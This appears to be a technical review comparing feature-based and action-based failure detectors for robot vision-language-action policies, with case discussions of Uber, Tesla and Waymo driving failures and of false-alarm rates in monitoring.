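| Kitchen | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.99 / 0.74 |
| Stack T | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.85 / 0.79 |

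Action consistency (ACC) led in seven of the twelve comparisons and the feature distance (LLMD) in three. ACC worked well where the failing robot made fast, jerky movements. LLMD tended to do better where the policy retried the same action endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the scene. In both cases, successive plans can agree perfectly even though the robot is failing.

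These areas don't clearly support Seligmann and colleagues' conclusion that only the combination is reliable across tasks. Over the twelve comparisons, ACC alone averages about 0.89, the combination 0.86 and LLMD 0.82. In the kitchen task with π0.5, adding LLMD to ACC reduced the area from 0.99 to 0.74. LLMD's own result there was unstable, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.82 over three repetitions, each with a different fixed noise sample.

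The better argument for combining them is that the combination can raise alarms earlier. Seligmann and colleagues also use a measure that penalizes late alarms, on which lower is better. With X-VLA in the kitchen, LLMD and ACC both separated failures perfectly, but LLMD scored 0.20 on this measure and ACC 0.25. On LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to LIBERO's simulated tasks, the combination averaged 0.18 with X-VLA, compared with 0.20 for LLMD and 0.27 for ACC. With π0.5, the combination did no better than ACC alone, scoring 0.47 to ACC's 0.46.

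### Learning from failures as well

A detector that has examples of failure can look for signs of failure instead of novelty. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted the late features of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces tokens, on ten long LIBERO tasks. Features from failing runs gathered in one region, which they call the "failure zone", regardless of the task. In one example, the features entered this zone only when the robot dropped a pot.

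Their detector, also called SAFE, is a small network that turns late features into a failure score. It learns from whole runs labelled as successes or failures. It has two versions: SAFE-MLP, which scores each step separately and adds up the results, and SAFE-LSTM, which uses a recurrent network to carry information forward from earlier steps. The table gives each version's AUROC in percent on familiar tasks (used in training) and new tasks (held back from training).

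| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0 in SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 72.7 / 73.5 | 90.1 / 80.4 | 73.5 / 73.3 | 89.5 / 84.8 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 70.2 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 84.5 | 77.0 / 71.1 | 88.9 / 80.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, late features | 67.1 / 69.5 | 92.1 / 84.6 | 75.8 / 70.3 | 90.2 / 71.3 |
| Variation among sampled actions | 62.8 / 65.4 | 77.0 / 74.5 | 77.2 / 75.2 | 68.4 / 67.9 |
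| STAC | – | 83.1 / 85.3 | 46.6 / 47.9 | 60.7 / 62.2 |
| STAC from single chunks | – | 85.5 / 81.2 | 68.5 / 69.4 | 68.7 / 70.4 |

On familiar tasks, the best feature score beats the best action score by more than seven points in three of the four settings and nearly ties it in the fourth. On new tasks, features do clearly better with OpenVLA and in SimplerEnv, a simulator that copies real robot set-ups, while an action score does slightly better in the other two settings. Token probabilities, the closest equivalent of a classifier's MSP, do little better than chance with OpenVLA.

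The comparison favoured the feature scores, however. All the feature scores in the table used recorded failures. The nearest-neighbour score, for example, is the distance to features from successful runs minus the distance to features from failed runs. The action scores used no failure data, and STAC used 10 samples per step instead of the 256 in the original. The gap may therefore be due as much to the failure data as to the features.

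Run length is another possible confound, because failed runs often continue until the time limit and a running total like SAFE-MLP's increases with every step. When Römer and colleagues added up scores over whole runs, they found that the totals detected failures late and mainly by run length. On Gu and colleagues' real robot, two example alarms came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

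SAFE's labels are also crude, because a run that fails at the last moment counts as a failure from its first step. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the training to avoid this. For each pair of a failed and a successful run, their main loss is:

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

The loss reaches zero once the failed run's peak score exceeds the successful run's by a margin *m*, so it doesn't require a high score before anything has gone wrong. A second term encourages the score to stay high after its sharpest rise. A version of the detector that labelled every step of a failed run as a failure was 19.4 percentage points less accurate with OpenVLA and 18.6 points less accurate with π0.

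Hide-and-Seek reads late features from the action tokens or the action head. The table gives its balanced accuracy, in percent, on new tasks. VLABench is another simulated benchmark.

| Policy and benchmark | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE-MLP | Best score from resampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 83.4 | 77.5 | 67.1 |
| π0, LIBERO | 89.2 | 80.1 | 73.2 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 71.3 | 64.1 | 59.1 |

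On a real robot arm, Hide-and-Seek reached 91.4% and 97.2% on new tasks from two groups, while SAFE-MLP reached 79.7% and 87.8%. Park and colleagues left resampled actions out of the real-robot test because resampling was too slow. In simulation, the action scores again used no failure data.

### New tasks

To compare features and actions fairly, researchers have to train an action detector on failures too. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *ActProbe* with two numbers per chunk: the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of successive chunks, and the overall size of the planned movements, since unusually large corrections often precede a failure. A small recurrent network receives these numbers along with the elapsed time and an encoding of the task description.

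Huang and colleagues used the highest score in the first quarter of each run to measure early detection. The table gives AUROC in percent. The feature scores come from SAFE, variants of it and nearest-neighbour methods, which all use the policy's hidden states. GR00T is a robot policy from Nvidia, and RoboCasa simulates household tasks.

| Policy and benchmark | Familiar tasks: ActProbe / best feature score | New tasks: ActProbe / best feature score |
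|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 80.1 / 79.6 | 71.4 / 62.8 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.3 / 80.9 | 73.8 / 67.9 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4 / 74.2 | 76.3 / 70.3 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | 70.0 / 74.9 | 73.8 / 73.1 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, long tasks | 82.7 / 80.9 | – |

With equal access to failures, actions predict failure better than features on new tasks in all four settings, though by less than a point with π0.5. On familiar tasks, features do better in two settings. Run length may affect these figures. If successful runs end as soon as the robot finishes, a quarter of a failed run contains more steps than a quarter of a successful one, so even a detector that only counted steps could score above 50%. Both ActProbe and SAFE-MLP could benefit from this difference in length.

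Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states mix the look of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a feature probe learns to recognize familiar scenes instead of signs of failure. Some of their results fit this. With π0, SAFE-MLP fell from 77.3% on familiar tasks to 58.9% on new ones, while ActProbe fell from 80.1% to 71.4%. But with π0.5 on the short tasks, SAFE-MLP fell only from 73.7% to 71.0%.

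The task description also accounts for much of ActProbe's advantage. In a test with GR00T on five kinds of task, ActProbe averaged 76.8% with the correct description and 67.3% without one, compared with 65.7% for SAFE-MLP. The meaning of the action signals apparently depends on the task, which would explain why the description helps.

A better test of the explanation comes from Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*. They ran detectors at three levels on the same 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. Their own detector estimates how much of the task remains. A linear formula, fitted to successful demonstrations, predicts this from activations in the policy's language model, with 1 at the start and 0 at the end. The score is:

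score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here *t* is the current step and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs average 100 steps, 40% of the task should remain at step 60. A prediction that 70% remains gives a score of 0.3, meaning the robot has fallen behind.

To test the detectors on familiar tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained them on all six tasks. To test them on new tasks, they trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, using every possible split. The table gives AUROC in percent for whole runs.

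| Detector | What it reads | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow density (lopO) | Image features from DINO | 88.1 | 66.7 |
| RND-OE | Visual input | 87.4 | 66.1 |
| logpZO | Policy activations | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| SAFE-MLP, trained on failures | Policy activations | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| Progress probe | Policy activations | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| ACE | Sampled actions | 79.3 | 84.3 |
| STAC | Sampled actions | 47.7 | 48.2 |

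The image features scored about eight points higher than the actions on familiar tasks, but about 18 points lower than ACE on new ones. A novelty score is almost bound to do poorly on new tasks, because their objects and movements are unfamiliar even when the robot succeeds.

The results for the policy activations contradict the strong form of Huang and colleagues' explanation. Three detectors used the same activations, but only logpZO, the novelty score, collapsed on new tasks. SAFE-MLP lost three points and the progress probe lost one. The activations must therefore contain signs of failure that carry over between tasks, and a suitably trained detector can find them. Hide-and-Seek's results with π0 support this, with a balanced accuracy of 88.5% on familiar tasks and 89.2% on new ones. On VLABench, however, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 71.3%, so better training doesn't always solve the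 problem. Neither study tested ActProbe, so nobody has compared the best feature detectors directly with the best action detector.

The progress probe's results call for some caution because its score includes elapsed time. In a run of 200 steps, twice the normal length, the expected share remaining is −1, so the score is 1 even if the activations indicate that the robot has finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a simple timer. The probe's warnings also came fairly late. At a threshold that flagged 5% of successes, it had caught 19% of failures halfway through the run and 54% after three quarters, compared with 37% and 59% for SAFE-LSTM.

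### Failures that look normal

Some failures involve neither a strange scene nor an erratic plan. Seligmann and colleagues note that their two scores can both miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores part of its instruction. FIPER is more likely to miss these failures because it flags a failure only when both scores are high. A progress probe is more likely to catch a robot that has stopped, because the task is no longer advancing.

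One subtle failure in Bhardwaj and colleagues' real-robot tests was an arm spilling a few coffee beans while pouring them into a bowl. The progress probe had an AUROC of only 26% for telling the moments after a spill from normal ones, which means it usually rated the normal moments as more abnormal. The researchers suggest that the spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the policy's activations much.

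Their other results make that explanation doubtful. On the same task, logpZO reached 74% from the policy's activations, and a progress probe trained without any coffee-bean runs reached 84%. The activations apparently did change, but the first probe scored them wrongly. Each task had only ten failed and ten successful runs, so chance may also have strongly affected the results. The overall ranking on the real robot is also uncertain. The reported averages for familiar tasks put the progress probe ahead of logpZO, 78% to 69%, but the plain averages of the six task scores put it behind, 72% to 76%.

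A failure can also consist of ordinary events in the wrong combination. It is normal for a gripper to close, but if it closes before reaching the bowl, it will grasp nothing. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to detect such combinations with MIND. A sparse autoencoder splits activations from the middle layers of a VLA into separate features. A feature gets a name such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closes next" if the named fact is true almost every time the feature is active. The name is kept only if it is also correct at least 90% of the time on runs that weren't used to choose it.

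A logistic model then learns from successful and failed runs. Its inputs record which named features are active, how long they stay active and how often they switch on and off. Because the model adds up a separate contribution from each input, an engineer can see which features caused an alarm.

On four simulated tasks with π0.5, MIND had an AUROC of 99.1%, compared with 98.8% for a monitor that used the full activations. The difference is within the margin of error, but MIND wrongly flagged 3% of successful runs, while the other monitor flagged 6%. MIND caught 99% of failures, typically 10 steps after they began, and the other monitor caught 95%, typically after 25 steps. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a timer that raises an alarm when a run lasts longer than 95% of successful ones. Its alarm came 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, so MIND was detecting more than run length.

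Results on a physical robot were much weaker. The AUROC was 70% for placing a pot and lid on a stove and 60% for stacking cups, and neither was reliably better than chance. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to detect. When a language model used the active features to write a diagnosis, it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with OpenVLA. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test an action score, so their work doesn't show that a feature monitor predicts failures better than actions do, although it does show that one can be easier to interpret.

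### Access and computing time

An engineer who uses a closed policy may only be able to monitor its actions. Where the internals are available, reading them adds very little computing time, because the policy computes most of them anyway. SAFE takes less than a millisecond per step. LLMD and ACC together lengthen a planning step from 77 to 78 milliseconds with π0.5 and from 136 to 139 with X-VLA. Resampling actions adds much more time. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. ACC and ActProbe avoid this delay by using only the chunks that the policy already produces.

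A failure detector that uses actions is also easier to transfer between policies than one that uses features. Hidden layers differ in size and meaning between policies, so a feature probe normally must be retrained for each one, whereas planned movements can have the same format. Huang and colleagues trained ActProbe on GR00T and applied it unchanged to π0.5, where its early AUROC ranged from 58.1% to 70.2% across six kinds of task. These scores are better than chance but well below its results on policies it was trained on.

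They also moved the detectors from a simulated arm to a real humanoid robot, again without retraining. On two picking tasks, ActProbe classified 11 of 24 runs correctly, SAFE-MLP 5 and single-chunk STAC 1. Always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever was better, would have been right at least 12 times, so none of the three detectors was good enough to use.

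## Would a feature monitor have caught known self-driving failures?

Public records of the best-known failures don't include the encoder's features, so we can make only informed guesses from what the cars detected and how they responded. A feature monitor might have helped in Tesla's crashes in poor visibility. In Uber's fatal 2018 crash, the clearest warning was in the system's outputs. Some of the Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes may have recognized the closures and driven in anyway.

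### Predicting failures in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can make a car fail many times and check which monitors gave a warning. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. Its score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on pictures of normal driving:

score = average over all pixels of (original value − reconstructed value)²

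SelfOracle's autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so fog or snow raises the score. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to scores from normal driving and sets the threshold to give the desired false-alarm rate. In the tests, conditions worsened until the car left the road or hit something. SelfOracle predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead.

Six seconds of warning is probably too optimistic for real roads. The researchers designed the tracks so that conditions worsened gradually, and they caution that this may partly explain the early alarms. A car that rounds a bend into low sun would get much less notice.

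SelfOracle also caught more failures than an older monitor, DeepRoad, with fewer false alarms and less computation. DeepRoad measures distances between features from VGG, a general-purpose image network, so a monitor that used only the image beat one that used features. This is weak evidence about current feature monitors, because VGG dates from 2014 and the car didn't use its features to steer.

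An image monitor gives a picture the same score whichever network is driving. But two networks can fail in different conditions, and you can't tell from the picture alone which conditions a particular network can handle. *DeepGuard* (2021), which also used reconstruction error, predicted up to 93% of one steering network's failures but only 80% of another's.

Attention maps show how strongly each pixel affects a network's steering. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the errors of PilotNet, a steering network from Nvidia. The second network predicted errors better from attention maps than from camera images, including errors of more than five degrees. This method requires recorded errors for training.

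*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) needs only data from normal driving. It turns each attention map into a score, either by averaging the map's values or by measuring how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. It predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead and outperformed SelfOracle.

Output scores then beat both. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested two ways of measuring uncertainty about the steering angle. One runs the same network several times with random units switched off. The other, a deep ensemble, runs several separately trained networks and measures how much they disagree:

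score = average over the networks of (steering angle − mean steering angle)²

If five networks steer by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees, the score, which is the variance of those angles, is 0.4. If fog changes the angles to −6, 1, 2, 4 and 9 degrees, the mean is still 2 degrees but the score rises to 23.6. Both methods outperformed SelfOracle and ThirdEye, and the ensemble detected most failures without any false alarms.

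This is good evidence for monitoring outputs, but an ensemble adds networks with their own encoders, so the disagreement may start in the features. The car also has to run all the networks on every frame. A short test without false alarms can't establish a very low false-alarm rate. If false alarms come at random, engineers need about 300 hours of normal driving without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they occur less than once in 100 hours.

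None of these monitors measures how far the steering network's own features are from normal. The simulator studies therefore lack the most important comparison here, between a modern distance score and an ensemble on the same drives.

### Unknown objects on the road

Road-anomaly benchmarks directly compare feature and output scores, but only on still images. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) used networks that label every pixel of a street scene and tested whether scores for each pixel could identify objects outside the known categories. One set of images has unknown objects, such as animals, anywhere in the scene, and the other has mostly small obstacles on the road ahead.

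The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve in percent.

| Score | What it uses | Anomalies | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Output | 28.0 | 15.7 |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| Embedding density | Features | 37.5 | 0.8 |
| Image resynthesis | Output and image | 52.3 | 37.7 |
| Maximized entropy | Output, after training on outliers | 85.5 | 85.1 |

Neither feature score beats the MSP on both sets. Embedding density, which uses a normalizing flow, is better on large anomalies but nearly useless on obstacles. One likely reason is that a small box on the road occupies only a few positions in a coarse grid of features.

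Image resynthesis generates a new street image from the network's labels and compares it with the real one. If the network has labelled a dog as road, the generated image shows bare road where the real one shows the dog. The method works fairly well because it checks the network's output against the real image, which neither a feature score nor an output score does alone.

Maximized entropy scores far higher because its network was first trained to give uncertain predictions on pictures of other objects. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) later got similar results without such training, using a stronger segmentation network and flagging pixels that don't fit any known class. This output score reached about 86% on anomalies and 88% on obstacles, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice between features and outputs.

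A car can't brake based on these scores alone. With a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, maximized entropy wrongly flags about 0.8% of normal road pixels, or 8,000 in every million. A car that braked for any flagged pixel would brake almost constantly, so the system has to group pixels into objects and track them from frame to frame.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gives a timeline of what the system detected (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

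| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

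Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it could not detect that the woman was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

A simple output monitor that raised an alarm at the third change in an object's classification could have detected the problem. The first two changes came 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, and the third came no later than 2.7 seconds before. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so Herzberg was then at least 54 metres ahead. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 29 metres, which leaves room for a one-second delay before braking.

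Such a rule is easy to invent after a crash. Classifications of distant objects may change often in normal driving, and we can't tell how many false alarms the rule would have raised without knowing how often Uber's system changed them.

We can only guess what a feature monitor would have done. A person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may have been rare in the training data, and the encoder's features for her may have fallen between those of several classes. But people and bicycles are both familiar, so the combination might not have looked unusual. The NTSB also attributes the classifications in its timeline to radar and lidar, so a monitor on the camera's encoder could have missed the confusion.

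Perception was only part of the failure, since the system had detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact. It identified a dangerous situation 1.2 seconds before impact but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary hard braking. An alarm from a feature monitor would have helped only if Uber had allowed it to slow the car. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also criticized Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of operators.

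### Tesla in glare and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, steers and brakes using camera images while a human driver supervises. Unlike Uber's test car, it had a monitor intended to detect poor visibility, the kind of problem that preceded the crashes. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it introduced this monitor, which it called a "degradation detection system", to warn the driver.

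The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the first stage of the investigation identified nine crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's files revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

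Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

Nobody outside Tesla knows whether the monitor uses the images, the features or the outputs. It seems to be at least partly a trained classifier, because NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), requests the training data, thresholds and error counts for two versions, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. If these versions use the driving network's features, these crashes are examples of a feature monitor failing.

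A standard distance score might not have done better. Hodge and colleagues distinguish between conditions outside a system's design and conditions that the design covers but the training handles poorly, such as a rare traffic sign. Glare, fog and dust are common on the road, so Tesla's training footage probably contains many examples. A score fitted to all that footage could rate a picture as normal even if glare hides the car ahead. Engineers could fit the score to clear pictures only, but it would then raise alarms at every sunset, including those that FSD handles well.

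A more promising feature monitor would learn to predict missed vehicles. Later frames could provide some of the labels. If a stationary truck first appears in the system's outputs when it is 20 metres away, it was almost certainly there a second earlier, when the system reported an empty lane. A classifier could then learn which features tend to precede such late detections. Tesla is not known to have tried this.

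An output monitor could have caught some of these failures too. A vehicle that was 40 metres ahead in one frame cannot vanish in the next, so a check on tracked objects could raise an alarm when FSD loses one without explanation. Where FSD never detected the vehicle, the outputs may have shown an empty road with high confidence. A direct check on the image, such as measuring the share of pixels that glare has turned pure white, might have been more useful in those cases.

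Perception was clearly part of the problem in this case, but an alarm also has to get the driver's attention in time. According to NHTSA's letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and what tests it ran on drivers' ability to recognize the alert. It also asks whether changes to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility led the system to miss more real problems.

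In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The document that opened this stage (NHTSA, 2026) lists six more incidents to examine. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. As of early December, the investigation appears to be still open, and no recall appears to have been issued.

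### Waymo in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have no human driver to warn, so the system has to recognize a closed lane and stay out of it. In 2026 it repeatedly failed to. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first incidents. In six events in April, cars in Phoenix did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

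Waymo attributes the May incidents to its cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These two problems need different monitors, and the report does not specify how many cars had each.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars. Its new software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The next day, another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

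California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. Later in November it issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns cars that do not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no final fix by the end of the month. Waymo says that no closed-lane incident caused a collision or injury. It isn't publicly known whether these incidents had the same causes as those in May.

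If a car failed to recognize the construction zone, a feature monitor might have detected something unusual, but the evidence for this is weak. Cones, signs and work vehicles are familiar objects, and Waymo has presumably trained on many construction zones. The arrangement of the objects may have made these sites difficult, and a score that averages features over the whole image could easily miss that. A classifier trained to recognize a closed lane from the features might do better. The system could compare the classifier's output with the planned path and raise an alarm if the car was about to enter a closed lane.

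If the car recognized the zone but prioritized another hazard, its features could have been normal. The mistake would then be in planning, and the natural choice would be an output monitor, which could raise an alarm whenever the planned path crosses a line of detected cones. The recall report does not explain what Waymo's existing onboard trajectory check did in the incidents.

Waymo's flood recall is a clearer example of a planning failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could slow down without stopping after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. A feature alarm would only have flagged a hazard the system had already detected. The attempt to pass the police may be similar, since police cars are familiar and the hard part is understanding why they are driving slowly across several lanes.

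Some of the useful evidence was outside the camera images. The Phoenix closures were planned, so a reliable list of roadworks could have kept cars away even if their vision failed. Waymo's June changes included better ways to identify planned closures and more help from remote staff.

The timing of the incidents was also a warning. The fleet had eight in 37 days. If they occurred independently at that rate, three or more would fall on the same day about once in 700 days. Three happened on 9 November, and a likely explanation is that several cars met the same closure or similar ones. After the first incident, Waymo could have sent other cars around that stretch of road. It could also have stored the features from that car and run a nearest-neighbour search for similar ones in the rest of the fleet, to detect a known failure instead of anything unfamiliar.

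### Data that could settle the question

The companies may already have much of the data needed to test these guesses. If Waymo kept the sensor recordings from the cars that entered closed lanes, it could replay them through the same version of the network and compute every score discussed here. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA requested nearly everything such a test requires. For the 15 seconds before each crash, it requested video, vehicle logs and the times at which the system detected poor visibility and alerted the driver. It also requested the monitor's thresholds and its counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, but didn't specifically request the encoder's features.

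For a fair comparison, a company would need to release or let a regulator examine:

- feature scores, output scores, detected objects and planned paths for the period before each incident, all with the same clock
- the same data from ordinary trips, including many through similar glare or roadworks where the car drove correctly
- the software version, and any records of what remote staff or the human driver knew and did.

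The test would need recordings of ordinary trips as well as crashes, because a score that rose before every Tesla crash might also rise at every sunset. Researchers would also have to set the thresholds before looking at the incidents, because they could nearly always find a rule that fits a few known failures.

Even complete records would leave a monitor's detection rate very uncertain, because serious failures are rare. If a monitor gave a timely alarm before all 11 of Waymo's autumn incidents, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate would be only 76%. This bound assumes the incidents are independent, and several cars at one closure would provide less evidence. Including near misses and cases where a remote operator or driver intervened would give a larger sample.

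The public currently gets far less than this. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire response in the visibility investigation, so no public version exists. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that redactions in federal crash records create a similar problem. Companies could publish the scores, alarm times and outcomes while keeping their footage and network weights private, provided a regulator could check the published results against the original recordings.

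## How often does a feature monitor raise false alarms, and what should the agent do when it fires?

When danger is rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms are false, even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of dangerous inputs and 5% of harmless ones. In a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and 49,995 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 530 is real.

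In general, if a share *p* of inputs is dangerous, *d* is the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Even if the monitor caught every dangerous input, only 1 alarm in 501 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, it would have to flag no more than about one in every 10,500 harmless inputs.

False alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms when a policy fails often, as today's robot policies do. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) recorded 66 failures in 481 simulated runs of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA. If a monitor caught 95% of those failures and flagged 5% of the successful runs, about three in four of its alarms would be real. But if the policy improved until it failed once in 1,000 runs, only about 1 in 54 of the same monitor's alarms would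 be real, so the monitor would need to flag a smaller share of successful runs.

### Early warnings from OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren tested whether OpenVLA's internal features change shortly before a failure. They ran five simulated tasks 20 times each with normal images, and again with the black rectangle that cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. At each step they recorded features from layers 8, 10 and 16 of the policy's 32-layer language model.

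They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features, to distinguish the last 20 steps before a failure from much earlier steps and from successful runs. A program set the time of each failure as the moment when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped something or stopped making progress, or as the time limit if none of these happened.

On failed runs with the rectangle, the layer-16 probe identified the last 15 steps before failure with an AUROC of 0.972. The layer-8 probe reached 0.952 and the layer-10 probe 0.801. Action disagreement, the output score in this test, reached 0.496, no better than guessing. However, as in several earlier robot comparisons, only the feature detector was trained on recorded failures.

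The result is also weak evidence of how well the probe would work in new situations. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the seed also fixed how the simulator altered each image. A test run could therefore be almost a copy of a training run, and the probe may have recognized moments it had already seen instead of signs of failure. Holding out some episodes wouldn't solve this if other runs recreated them, so a proper test needs new starting positions and seeds.

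When Mahato and Ren applied the same probe to images that jittered from side to side, its AUROC fell to 0.689. This is still above chance, so the probe had learned more than what a black rectangle looks like. It may have learned to recognize poor images in general, or to track how far the task had progressed.

They also changed the balance of red, green and blue in the images, and the policy succeeded in all 100 runs. AUROC is undefined without failures, but these runs show that a visible distribution shift can be harmless. A detector that flagged the new colours would have raised a false alarm on every run. Counting the probe's warnings on these runs would help show whether it responds to failure or to any change in the image. The perfect success rate is puzzling because the policy failed 43 times in 100 with normal images, so something other than colour may have differed between the two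 sets of runs.

The probe raised many alarms even with normal images. Mahato and Ren set its threshold so that 5% of steps in normal runs exceeded it, and required two such steps in a row for a warning. Each warning lasted three steps, and the next could not start until five steps later. The layer-16 probe still gave 3.32 warnings per normal run. The reported figures imply runs of about 380 steps. If crossings were independent, a run of that length would produce less than one warning on average. High scores must therefore have come in clusters, which makes requiring two in a row much less effective. Some of the warnings may have been correct, since many of the normal runs failed. But the researchers counted warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold, so new runs could produce even more.

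### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal calibration limits false alarms only if new successful runs come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Römer and colleagues rely on this assumption, and so does *SAFE*. *SAFE* also changes the threshold during the run, because a score that is normal late in a task may be unusual at the start.

Treating each run as one data point accounts for the similarity between successive frames, but whole runs can also resemble one another. Suppose an engineer records 99 normal runs over three days, and daylight affects the score far more than anything else. Runs from the same day then score alike, so the 99 runs provide little more evidence than three. A fourth day has a one-in-four chance of scoring highest. If it does, nearly every run that day could trigger an alarm, even though the engineer aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%.

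Conditions also change after calibration. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operators' behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment. For example, a new lamp could raise the score on every run without causing any failures, and the guarantee would no longer limit the false alarms.

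Even when the guarantee holds, most alarms can be false if failures are rare. If 1% of runs fail and the monitor catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of successes, only about one alarm in seven is real. *SAFE* describes an alarm at the 5% level as declaring a failure with 95% nominal confidence, which is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the run will fail.

### Earlier warnings and more false alarms

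A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, raise an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for several frames in a row. Waiting also delays correct alarms. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels six metres during a three-frame wait.

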